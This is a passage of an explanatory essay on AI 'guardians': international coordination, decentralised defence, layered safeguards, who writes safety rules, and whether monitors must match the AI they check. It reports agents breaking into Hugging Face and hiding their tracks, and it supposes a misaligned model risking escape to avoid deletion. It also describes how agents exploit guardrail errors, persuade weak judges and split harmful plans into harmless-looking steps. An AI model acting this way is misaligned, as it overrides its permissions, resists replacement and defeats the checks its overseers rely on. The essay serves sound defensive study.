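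### Where governments stood in November 2026

Neither the alliance nor the network exists as proposed, although parts of both do. The United States already had export controls on chips when Amodei wrote, and he supported two pending bills, MATCH and OVERWATCH, as a first step towards tightening them. LawZero, which has Canadian and German funding, resembles one laboratory in Bengio's network, but it has no sister laboratories. Company coalitions for cyber defence, such as Glasswing, are further along than either proposal.

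Neither plan puts dialogue first, but it is the newest development between states. In September 2026 American and Chinese officials held a dialogue on AI within their trade negotiations for the first time, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a report in Chinese state media. Later that month, at the White House, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) adds that Trump was reluctant at the time to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026) reports that he had already opposed calls to slow down, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

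On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected both sides in the talks to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", as quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He added that nobody should have illusions about the two countries' differences. Trump and Xi were due to meet again around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, according to News' *China, US hold political dialogue as Xi set to host Trump* (2026).

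The alert channel could be useful even between governments that intend to keep racing. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power company during a test, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, a quick warning could stop Beijing from mistaking the intrusion for a state attack. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A government also can't warn anybody about an incident that the company responsible hasn't noticed, and OpenAI identified its own agents only after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in.

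Some want the US-China dialogue to do more. In July, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. The American think tank IFP recommends using the talks with China to draft joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways of verifying them. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to work together on verification, which would include some of the states left out of the US-China talks.

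## Many defenders instead of one guardian

Amodei's coalition and Bengio's network would both give the strongest AI to a chosen group. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, instead wants defences that work without anyone in charge. Besides guardian AI, his plan includes measures such as cleaner air and safer software, which protect people whether the attacker is a machine, a criminal or a government.

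### Buterin's d/acc

Fortune (2023) described Buterin's November 2023 essay, *My techno-optimism*, as a response to a manifesto by Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who wants technology to advance faster. Buterin agreed that delaying technology is very harmful, but he thought AI was fundamentally different from other inventions and needed unusual care. He also complained, in a passage quoted by the cryptocurrency news site Unchained, that both sides of the AI debate had too many plans for "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power" in the hope that they would use it well.

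Buterin called his alternative "d/acc", where "acc" means acceleration and the "d" can mean defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. In *d/acc* (2025), a review of the idea's first year, he favours technologies that help defenders more than attackers and that spread power instead of concentrating it in an elite. A technology has to do both, so a surveillance system like the AI nanny's would fail because it would put one party in command, even though it might protect people well. A cheap drone that anyone can arm would also fail, because it spreads power but mostly helps attackers.

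Buterin wants defence to work as it does in Switzerland, or in Zomia, a highland region of Southeast Asia whose peoples long lived largely outside any state. Mountains protect whoever lives in them, whereas peasants who rely on a feudal lord's castle have to obey him because he can shut them out. If defence is easy, small communities can live as they like without a strong ruler, so his 2023 essay, as BeInCrypto quotes it, calls for making the world "more defense-favoring".

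His examples come from several fields:

- In biology, he wants open-source vaccines and cleaner indoor air.
- In cybersecurity, he wants encryption and zero-knowledge proofs, which let people prove, for instance, that they hold a valid government ID without revealing who they are.
- For information, he praises Community Notes, a feature of the social network X. Users write corrections to misleading posts, and a correction appears only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. He also likes prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the odds serve as a forecast.

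Most of this needs no coordination. An air filter in one school works whether or not the next school has one. Buterin reported progress on all these examples in his 2025 review, though he founded the movement and was listing successes.

Buterin doesn't rely on such defences alone, and he accepts that filters and encryption might not be enough against superintelligence. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc"* (2025) reports two further measures from the review. One makes the users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for harm. The other is a "soft pause" that could cut the world's computing power by 90–99% through controls on industrial-scale hardware. Buterin would use the pause only if liability proved too weak. Under one version, the chips would need fresh signatures from several international bodies every week. Each signature would cover all chips or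 none, so nobody could switch off a rival's chips and keep their own running. The design is careful, but it would still give a few institutions the power to shut down these chips worldwide.

### What law-abiding owners will not do

A year before d/acc, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made the opposite case in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (October 2022). He doubted that well-behaved AI systems would protect people from a rogue one, and his reason had less to do with intelligence than with what the systems' owners would permit.

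Suppose a hundred companies have AI systems that obey them, and one system escapes its owner's control. The companies ask their AIs how to make the world safe from it. An honest answer might be to break into every computer where the rogue could hide, or to shut down data centres in other countries. The companies refuse because these measures are illegal and some could start a war. Their AIs may be more capable than the rogue, but unlike the rogue, they can use only methods that their owners, the law and the public accept.

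Byrnes also wrote about nuclear weapons. Seth Herd, commenting under *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, calls them the gun humanity has pointed at its own head. A rogue AI would not need to build an arsenal if it could trick a government into using its own. Herd concludes that only nonproliferation (keeping dangerous AI out of most hands) and a benevolent takeover are likely to work in the long run, and both are close to the plans Buterin wanted to avoid.

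The argument is strongest when defenders start late. It would be drastic for a government to make every hospital replace its software overnight, but spreading the same work over five years would be ordinary maintenance. Byrnes's problem therefore shrinks with each defence built in advance, though it doesn't disappear, because people can't protect a city from a nuclear missile the way they can patch software.

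The outcome also depends on how strong the first rogue AI is. The post *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that it might be weak. A misaligned model that expects its developer to replace it within months may prefer a small chance of success to certain deletion, or it may overestimate its abilities. Early failures of this kind would warn everyone else. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit this pattern to some extent, since they hid their tracks badly. But people mostly notice agents that hide badly, so such cases can't rule out better-hidden ones.

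Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, thinks concentration of power is a greater risk than rogue AI. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) supports having many competing AI companies as well as open-weight models. He argues that broad access is the best way to let defenders secure their own sites. This goes further than Project Glasswing, which chose approved defenders. Asked what would change his mind, he said he would have to believe that an AI model "by itself could pose a material extinction risk". Byrnes thinks this is a serious possibility, so the two could disagree about how many guardians there should be even if they valued freedom equally.

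Competing AIs would restrain one another only while none pulled far ahead. Bengio and colleagues note in their 2025 proposal for Scientist AI that two countries with nuclear weapons can keep the peace because each knows that an attack could lead to its own destruction. That deterrent disappears if one country finds a way to destroy the other with near certainty.

### When another guardian helps

Naam wants AI developers to "use each other's AIs, to check each other's AIs". The benefit depends on what the extra checks cover and whether they fail together. Three guardians that each miss a harmful action 10% of the time would all miss it 0.1% of the time if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they always failed together.

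| Arrangement | Calculation | Chance that harm gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent checks on one action | 0.1³ | 0.1% |
| The same checks, with a 5% chance of a flaw that defeats all three | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1³ | about 5.1% |
| One check at each of three places, where one breach is enough | 1 − 0.9³ | about 27% |
| Three independent checks at each of the three places | 1 − 0.999³ | about 0.3% |

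The shared flaw makes the three checks' combined failure rate about fifty times higher. Adding seven more checks with the same flaw would still leave a failure rate of 5%. Guardians can share a flaw because they come from the same supplier, were trained on similar data or are vulnerable to the same trick. A mediocre check of a different kind can therefore help more than another copy of a good one. Two independent checks that miss 10% and 30% of harmful actions together let through 3%, less than the three with the shared flaw.

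Extra checks also block more harmless work. If each of the three wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions and any of them can veto, together they block about 3%. Requiring a majority vote cuts that to about 0.03%, but lets through 2.8% of harmful actions instead of 0.1%.

Attackers can also make many attempts. If each of the 700 or so agents that attacked Hugging Face had made one independent attempt against the best arrangement for a single action, which fails 0.1% of the time, the chance of at least one success would have been about 50%.

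The third row of the table, one guard at each of three places, is closest to a world of scattered defenders. Three separate guardians have a 27% chance of losing at least one place but only a 0.1% chance of losing all three. A single guardian that protects all three places, and fails everywhere when it fails, has a 10% chance of losing all of them. Separate guardians are better if a breach stays where it happens, as when criminals lock one hospital's computers, but worse if one breach reaches everybody, as with an engineered virus.

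### Narayanan and Kapoor's layers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, reject relying on either a single guardian or a single barrier. Their Knight First Amendment Institute paper, *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, argues that nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on one chokepoint. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such physical bottleneck, and other developers can match the strongest models within months. If somebody finds a much cheaper way to train a model, the barrier fails, and a society that relied on it has no other defense.

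They would rather have several defences of different kinds. Origo, a Hungarian news site, reported in September 2026 that they proposed four layers:

1. Developers try to give AI systems goals that don't conflict with people's.
2. Operators limit what a system can do if its goals turn out to be wrong, for example by keeping it off the open internet and monitoring it as it works.
3. Defenders use AI to detect and repel attacks on companies and infrastructure.
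4. Operators plan how to restore vital systems after an attack succeeds.

A guardian AI could monitor an agent in the second layer or defend the agent's possible targets in the third. Most other proposals lack the fourth layer, where backups that an attacker can't reach limit the damage even if every guardian has failed.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) emphasize the second layer, arguing that extra money for controlling agents would achieve more than extra money for aligning them. They think known methods would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face and that OpenAI did not take adequate precautions. They propose research on controlling stronger agents, ready-made tools, and changes inside companies so that people use those tools. They would also make AI companies liable for what their agents do, as in Buterin's plan.

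But they concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, which is a bad sign for a layer that depends on those companies. David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee who led the drafting of its safety framework, sees the same weakness. He wants redundant safeguards because he considers human error inevitable, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*.

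The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disagrees more sharply. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes Kapoor and Narayanan's earlier position that control can reduce the risk sufficiently without alignment. Kapoor and Narayanan now include alignment as one of their four layers, which narrows the disagreement, but they still expect less from it than the AI Futures Project does.

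The layers also depend on different people, and the first two work only if whoever runs the model cooperates. If each of the four layers failed independently 10% of the time, all four would fail together 0.01% of the time. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, removes its safeguards and runs it without supervision bypasses the first two, which raises the failure rate to 1%. Both figures assume that the layers fail independently, but a single stolen administrator's password might let an agent escape its sandbox, switch off the defenders' alarms and delete the backups.

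### Where defence has the advantage

The offence-defence balance describes whether attacking or defending is cheaper and quicker at a given level of technology. Both the balance and the quality of the evidence about it vary by field.

Defence has its best record in cybersecurity. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs until it breaks. Fuzzers and similar tools have found flaws on a superhuman scale for years, and anybody can download them. They became mainly defensive tools because defenders paid for much of their development and can examine their own systems more closely than outsiders can. AI could become a mainly defensive tool in a similar way.

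The change was painful, though. When worms first spread across the internet, attackers had the advantage for a time, and 15-year-olds took down leading shopping sites and search engines. Kapoor and Narayanan think AI agents might plausibly upset the balance again, but say nobody can yet be certain. The slow repairs under Project Glasswing favour attackers in the short run, though less so where companies fix their own code. Schools, hospitals and small government agencies often lack the staff to do this, and broad access to a strong model would do little for them without people to act on its findings. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to pay for AI-assisted testing of these organisations and reward experts who report flaws.

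In biology, defenders have the advantage until somebody releases a pathogen, and then the attacker does. Before a release, an attacker has to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and master laboratory skills that written instructions don't teach. Defenders can intervene at each step, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. Kapoor and Narayanan also suggest asking trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI, so that they find gaps in the defences before attackers do. These measures work whether or not the attacker uses AI.

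Once a pathogen is released, the attacker has the advantage. Bengio and colleagues use this case in the Scientist AI paper to show why good AIs may fail to stop a bad one. Even with superhuman help, developing and distributing a vaccine would take months, because people have to test, manufacture and deliver it. If infections doubled every four days, 100 would become about 18,000 in a month and, if nothing slowed the spread, nearly 600 million in three months. A smarter guardian could design the vaccine faster, but design is only part of the delay.

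Buterin's emphasis on indoor air makes more sense here than his proposals for vaccines. If each infected person would infect 1.8 others and cleaner air prevents half of those infections, each person infects 0.9 others and the outbreak shrinks. Filters work from the first day because they don't have to be designed for a particular pathogen. They would do less against a disease that spreads by touch or through water, and an attacker who knew about the filters could choose such a disease.

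The claim that defenders have the advantage has the weakest support in the area of information, where the record does not justify it. Buterin's review praises the performance of Community Notes and the rise of prediction markets, but a tool's popularity does not show that truth is beating falsehood. A Community Notes correction needs agreement between opponents, so it may appear after most readers have seen the post, and on the most divisive questions it may never appear.

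### Who pays for defences that nobody commands

Decentralised defence avoids giving one guardian power over everyone, but it also gives nobody the duty to install filters or repair a hospital's software. RAND, an American research organisation, argues that individuals, companies, and local and national governments can all build resilience, as they did in civil defence and in preparing for terrorism after 2001. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that the work needs many decision-makers. They suspect that this makes it unattractive to a US government that struggles to pass laws and coordinate its agencies, and that can much more easily issue an order restricting a few AI companies.

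The record on pandemics supports their suspicion. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, published in the two computer scientists' newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, cites a 2019 report that warned a respiratory pathogen could kill 50 to 80 million people. The report estimated that adequate preparation would cost only $1–2 per person per year in most countries. At least 11 high-level panels have recommended improvements since the 2009 swine flu pandemic, but governments never made most of those improvements. Even after COVID-19, they funded only a fraction of what was needed. The article attributes this to voters, who reward politicians more for relief after a disaster than for preparation before it.

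Markets haven't filled the gap in cybersecurity either. Companies spend enough to keep losses from everyday attacks manageable, but a firm that neglects its defences doesn't pay for the damage that spreads to others. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, has warned that losses from a severe cyberattack could greatly exceed what insurers can absorb, and it does not cover the worst attacks by states.

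## Who writes the rules a guardian enforces

Even when defence is spread among many guardians, somebody has to write the rules each one enforces. A guardian that makes no mistakes in checking will still enforce a bad rule, and the rules matter more as checking becomes automatic. Ammann writes that as AI takes over the proofs in ARIA's programme, trust "concentrates into the specs" and the assumptions around them.

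### Three decisions in one rule

To write a safety specification, people must decide what counts as harm, how much risk of that harm is acceptable, and how to turn both into a condition that a machine can check.

Suppose a hospital's AI agent sends records to a research company, and the patients want nobody outside the hospital to find out who is ill. A programmer turns this into a rule that no outgoing file may contain a name from the patient list. The agent tries to send a file with a postcode, a date of birth and a rare diagnosis. The gatekeeper proves that the file contains no names from the list and lets it through, although anybody who knows the area can work out whose record it is.

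A better rule would require every combination of postcode and birth date in the file to match at least 20 patients. Choosing 20 is a decision about acceptable risk, because an outsider who guesses which of the 20 patients a record belongs to will be right one time in 20. But if all 20 have the same diagnosis, the outsider learns it without guessing, so the rule still doesn't capture what the patients meant.

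Patients know best what they fear and have a claim to help decide how much risk is acceptable, but few of them could write the rule the guardian enforces. Programmers can write it, but in doing so they also decide what counts as harm, and they may not notice.

Acceptable risk is the least settled of the three. Engineers in nuclear energy and aviation use curves that relate the size of an accident to how often it may happen. A curve might allow an accident that kills at least one person once in 100 years, but one that kills at least 100 people only once in 100,000 years. AI has no equivalent. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that, because society has never accepted a risk tolerance for AI, developers can claim to be safe by thresholds that nobody can verify.

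### Companies and their customers

Companies write most of the rules today. OpenAI's main rulebook is the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final text. Neither developers nor users can override its hard rules, such as the ban on helping someone build a bomb. These rules mostly forbid behaviour that could contribute to catastrophes, cause direct physical harm or break the law. Most other rules are defaults that can be overridden. For example, the model will usually mock a user who asks it to.

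The Model Spec covers the model itself, not a separate guardian, but writing rules for a guardian involves many of the same decisions. For example, the Model Spec's guidance for agents favours reversible actions proportionate to the task.

OpenAI argues that more intelligent models will still need written rules. Intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong, but it does not determine how to trade one value against another. If the only rule were to be "helpful and safe", the model would decide everything else, and people would have no specific rule to dispute. This is a good argument for having written rules, but it does not show that OpenAI should write them.

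Anthropic trains Claude on a similar document, a set of plain-language principles it calls a constitution. Anthropic also writes the template that its auto mode enforces.

Customers also write rules: White Circle's customers choose its filters' policies, and operators using Nvidia's software list what an agent may do. This makes sense because a customer such as a hospital knows more about its own records than an AI company does. But the people an agent could harm are often not the customers. Patients don't choose the hospital's monitor, and a hospital that earns money from research has a reason to choose a lenient one.

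### What governments leave to the companies

The frontier companies also set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, beyond which they promise stronger safeguards. The EU's AI Act and a Californian law, SB-53, are part of a trend towards requiring such safety frameworks. But according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), the companies have set the thresholds ad hoc and with little justification, and the thresholds differ even in the kinds of risk they address. The paper warns that these differences could start a race to the bottom and develops common thresholds.

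A government can also write rules and keep them private. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that the US government had met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large companies in August to end confusion about how it regulates frontier models. Smaller AI companies were unhappy that the rulebook stayed private. Outsiders can't quote it the way they can quote the Model Spec against OpenAI.

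On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies agreed to four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, particularly around cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
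2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The Accord names broad areas of harm but sets no acceptable level of risk and no test that a machine could apply. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to set standards themselves.

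Its wording also limits what an audit can find. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the commitment to ensure that each company's technology "behaves as intended". The auditor likewise assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". The company decides what is intended, so a monitor that misses one harmful action in six could pass if the company designed it to that standard.

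Such an audit would still be useful. OpenAI did not intend its agents to break into Hugging Face, and an auditor might have noticed that the test environment could not contain them. The signatories acknowledge that it may make sense to turn the four steps into law later, but for now the companies choose the standard and promise to meet it.

### Asking the public

AI companies have tried consulting the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults what rules an AI should follow. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes the method. Participants used Polis, an online platform, to propose statements and vote on one another's. The researchers turned the results into a constitution and trained a language model to follow it.

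They compared this model with one trained on principles from the developer. The model based on public input showed less bias across nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics and helpfulness. It tended to reframe contentious topics positively instead of refusing to answer. The participants all lived in one country, and the bias tests did not measure whether they would have thought the model behaved as they had asked.

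Two years later, OpenAI ran a wider consultation, *Collective alignment* (2025), in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts. They ranked four possible answers to every prompt and explained their choices. A language model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. Disagreements mostly concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

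The 80% agreement is weaker support for the Model Spec than it looks. If it was measured on pairs of answers, random rankings would agree half the time. OpenAI acknowledges that its ranking model had learned from data on human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than the Model Spec.

The participants never saw the resulting rules. OpenAI used two methods to turn their answers into proposed changes. In one, a language model looked for patterns of disagreement, drafted changes and tested whether they improved agreement. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes. The researcher inferred that participants would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, an inference the automated method missed. But the researcher's method becomes impractical as the number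 of participants grows.

OpenAI employees then reviewed the proposals. They adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on principle or because they were impractical. OpenAI also said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules with higher authority, especially those at the top level. That level includes the rules that forbid serious harm, so the public had the least influence over the rules that matter most to a guardian. One justification is that participants judged single answers and could not see, for example, whether a permissive rule would allow manipulation on a large scale, though a company can always give this justification.

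Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, treat Anthropic's experiment and Meta's Community Forums as initial steps. Both companies, like OpenAI, asked the public for advice but kept the power to decide.

### From many opinions to one rule

Even if the public decided, somebody would still have to choose how to combine its opinions. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* (2024) warns that simple methods can produce results that seem irrational. Suppose the hospital's patients can vote to release anything without names (A), require 20 matches (B) or release no records (C). One third prefer A to B to C, another third B to C to A, and the last third C to A to B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No rule beats both others, so whoever decides which pair to vote on first can decide the winner.

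ARIA has tried to address this problem through its Safeguarded AI programme. Its October 2024 call offered £3.4m for work on public deliberation, bargaining between groups with irreconcilable goals, and drawing accident curves for high-stakes AI. ARIA funded six teams, whose subjects include AI that follows the law and ways of verifying safety without revealing private data. One team, from the AI & Democracy Foundation, designs deliberative processes for writing formal safety specifications, according to *Adoption*, a page on its website.

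In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) use social choice, the theory of combining individual preferences, to study which options a society should allow when each person ranks the options and says which ones are acceptable. One of their examples is an energy grid whose operators must decide what an automated system may do without human approval. Dong and colleagues give three reasons to rule out an option: too few people accept it, it imposes too much on a minority, or a clearly better one exists.

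A limited veto protects minorities. Suppose 25 people out of 100 reject an option and all rank it near the bottom of a list of ten. Under the basic version, a quarter of the people can, at worst, block just under a quarter of the list, which here means their two least-liked options. A second version compares the number of objectors with the number of people who accept the option. If the other 75 all accept it, there are a third as many objectors as accepters, so the objectors can block their three least-liked options. This version also rules out any option that fewer than half of the people accept.

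Dong and colleagues tested these rules on five datasets, including political surveys, a study of who should receive a donated kidney, and 319 cases in which people ranked four AI answers to an ethical question. In 50 of the 319 cases, a simple majority rule allowed an answer that the basic veto would have blocked. In 52 cases, the basic veto allowed an answer that fewer than half accepted. The second version avoided both problems in all five datasets.

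A stronger veto for minorities can mean that every option is vetoed by someone, and a guardian would then block everything. Adding the third reason makes the rules much stricter, and in the kidney data it left little more than one option in 100.

The method also assumes that people answer honestly, and it depends on whoever writes the list of options. If that person added ten near-copies of one harmful option to the original list of ten, a quarter of the people could block at most four of the eleven harmful versions under the basic veto. The other seven would pass if nobody else objected.

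### A bargain over a reservoir

Bargaining theory gives a different way to settle a disagreement, and the choice of method can greatly affect the outcome. Suppose an AI agent controls a reservoir above a town. The operator earns more when the gatekeeper accepts a higher risk of flooding, and the residents want a lower risk. Let x be the ceiling on that risk, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (the highest anyone proposes). The operator gains x and the residents get 1 − x², so each equal increase in the ceiling hurts the residents more than the one before.

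One method maximises the sum of the two sides' gains, x + 1 − x². A small increase in x raises the operator's gain by 1 per unit and reduces the residents' gain by 2x per unit, so the sum peaks where these are equal, at x = 0.50. The mathematician John Nash proposed maximising the product of the gains, x(1 − x²), which peaks at x = 1/√3, or about 0.58. Somebody who cares most about the worse-off side would raise x until both sides gain the same, at about 0.62.

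| Method | Ceiling | Operator gets | Residents get | Ceiling if the residents' scale doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Largest product | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Best result for the worse-off side | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.78 |

The method that favours the worse-off side allows the most flooding, because on this scale the operator is worse off. The last column shows the results when everything the residents receive counts double, giving them 2(1 − x²). The sum method then gives a much stricter ceiling, and the worse-off method a much looser one. Only Nash's product is unaffected. To use either of the other methods, someone must first decide how to compare the operator's money with the residents' safety.

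Nash's method instead depends on what each side gets if the talks fail. The table assumes that both would get nothing. If the residents had a legal right that guaranteed them 0.5 without an agreement, the ceiling would fall from 0.58 to about 0.41. That change is larger than the difference between any two methods in the table before the scale doubles. If the residents could stop the project and keep the full value of 1, they would have no reason to accept any risk.

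The choice of method is therefore a political decision, even if a program then does the calculation. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that equal weighting, consensus and helping the worst-off each express different priorities. It recommends that researchers report who defines a safety limit and whether the limit suppresses some groups more than others. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) question whether equal treatment, such as equal votes, is the right starting point when a decision affects people to very different degrees, such as a family below the dam and one on the hill.

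### Who decides which readings are plausible

Bengio's cautious guardrail suggests a way to avoid settling on one rule. It could keep several readings of "harm" and block whatever any plausible reading condemns. For the hospital, a designer might give it three:

| Reading of "harm" | Probability |
|---|---|
| A patient's name leaves the hospital | 0.60 |
| An outsider could work out whose record it is | 0.37 |
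| Any information about patients leaves without their consent | 0.03 |

This guardrail would block the file with the rare diagnosis, because the file fails the second reading. That improves on the programmer's rule, which checked only for names, and nobody had to foresee the trick with the postcode.

Suppose the agent tries to publish the number of flu patients that the hospital treated last week. This is harmful only under the third reading. The guardrail blocks publication if it keeps every reading with at least 1% of the probability, but allows it if it requires 5%, so whoever sets the cut-off decides whose idea of harm the guardrail enforces.

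People also choose the probabilities to some extent. A theory about the weather gains or loses probability as forecasts succeed or fail, but the evidence for a reading of harm is what people have said and done about it. A guardrail that learns from the managers' emails may give the third reading almost no weight, while one that learns from patients' complaints may put it first. The starting weights can also favor crude definitions of harm over careful ones, which take more bits to write down. If the weight halves with every extra bit, a definition that is ten bits longer starts with about a thousandth of the weight.

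The economics paper *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) examines the related problem of how a planner should combine the preferences of people who are unsure how to value outcomes. Under its rules, the planner may not discard a way of valuing outcomes that everybody finds plausible. This would stop a designer from dropping a reading that all the patients share. It would help less when some patients find a reading obvious and others find it absurd.

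A consultation could collect patients' different interpretations of harm instead of seeking agreement on one. The guardrail would apply every interpretation that had enough support, so disagreement among patients would make it stricter instead of being averaged out. Someone would still have to decide how much support is enough, and the hospital has a reason to keep the list short, because each extra interpretation can add refusals but never remove them.

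## Whether a guardian must be as capable as the AI it checks

A guardian can enforce a rule only if it can tell when an agent is about to break it, and researchers disagree about how capable that requires it to be. When Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025, he said that a guardrail must be "at least as smart as the AI agent" it monitors (TRT World, *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, 2025). He was explaining why LawZero needed funding to train its system on the scale of the strongest models. The opposing view is that checking can be far easier than doing. A program that knows only the rules of chess can tell whether a grandmaster's move is legal, though it can't tell whether the move is good.

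### An agent that learns the guard's mistakes

Bengio explained to 80,000 Hours in 2026 that an agent that learns from rewards may discover where its guardrail makes mistakes, especially if it can see which proposals the guardrail refused.

Companies can use a small network that recognises particular harms, but Bengio expects a smarter agent to find a loophole in it. A full-scale language model is harder to fool but may have hidden goals of its own. Wiblin, the interviewer, understood that Anthropic had chosen Claude Mythos Preview to monitor itself because it did the job better than other models. He saw a contradiction in this, since a company that doesn't trust the model as an agent has little reason to trust it as a guard. He would welcome even a much less intelligent guard if it were built very differently. Bengio agreed completely, so he no longer seems to treat "at least as smart" as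 a strict condition.

His remedy for a weaker guard is to have it report its uncertainty about each answer and reject whatever it can't judge. Suppose the limit on the probability of harm is 0.05, and the guardrail estimates 0.02 for two actions. For a routine file copy, its range is 0.01 to 0.03, so it allows the action. For an unfamiliar database change, its range is 0 to 0.4, and it rejects the action because the probability could be above the limit.

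If a guardrail refuses every action it can't judge, a less capable one should mainly refuse more actions rather than miss more harmful ones. If an agent proposes 500 actions a day and the guardrail can't judge 1% of them, it refuses five. If it can't judge 20%, it refuses 100, and the agent's owner will probably switch the guardrail off. The refused actions would also tend to be the unusual ones that the owner wanted a stronger agent for.

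Estimating uncertainty doesn't help when the guardrail is confidently wrong. Bengio describes the estimate as improving the odds, not as a source of his mathematical guarantees. His stronger answer is to train the agent and the guardrail together, but only a developer who builds both can do that, and LawZero's first product is supposed to check other companies' agents.

### Where checking is easier than doing

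*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) requires a good checker to accept only true claims, to take far less work than producing an answer, and not to be systematically fooled by a system trained to fool it. According to the paper, such checkers exist today only for formal proofs, program execution and the rules of games. This is why a few hundred lines of code can check the proofs of a far more capable AI. Simple prohibitions work similarly, since a program that blocks every connection to outside addresses doesn't need to understand what the agent is trying to send.

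Code with tests is a weaker case because running a program shows only what it does on the inputs tested, so a hostile author can add a fault that appears only on one unusual input.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* argues that human raters and AI judges fail as checkers when a system is optimized hard enough against them. In one of its simulations, a system generated 4,096 candidates and kept the one that the checker scored highest. When the checker's scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, quality improved only half as much as it would have with a perfect checker. The paper also cites a 2023 experiment in which a model was trained against a fixed AI judge. The judge's scores kept rising, but true quality eventually fell.

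Even an agent that isn't hostile is searching for a guardrail's errors if it keeps rewording a refused action until one version passes.

Research on informal mathematics gives some support to the view that a guardian can be less capable than the AI it checks. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models wrote solutions to very hard problems, people marked each step as right or wrong, and each model then judged its own steps. The share of judgments that matched the human marks was higher than the share of steps that were correct. The paper takes this as a sign that checkers may not need to be as powerful as the strongest problem-solvers. But a checker that approved every step would match the human marks on exactly the correct steps, so a higher score shows only that the models flagged more wrong steps than correct ones. The models also weren't trying to hide their errors.

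Checking an answer isn't always easier than producing one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) mentions one experiment in which checking had no advantage on a test of factual questions, and another in which models seemed better at producing answers than at checking them. The paper argues that neither result refutes the advantage of checking in general, since the advantage may depend on the kind of task.

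A weak guard does badly when the AI it checks can try to persuade it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews experiments in which a single model argues for an answer and a weaker judge can question it. When the model had to defend the wrong answer half the time, judges were less accurate than when two models argued for opposite answers. The model caused many of the human judges' errors by obscuring the relevant evidence. A guardrail that considers an agent's reasons is in the same position as these judges, which supports Anthropic's decision to withhold such reasons from its auto mode check.

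Long plans are hard to check because harmless steps can combine to cause harm. An agent that takes 500 actions could do damage with just two of them, such as switching off a backup and later emptying a folder. A guard that checked every combination would have to examine 124,750 pairs and more than 20 million groups of three. A good guard would instead recognise the plan's purpose, but to do that it would need to understand the plan nearly as well as the agent does.

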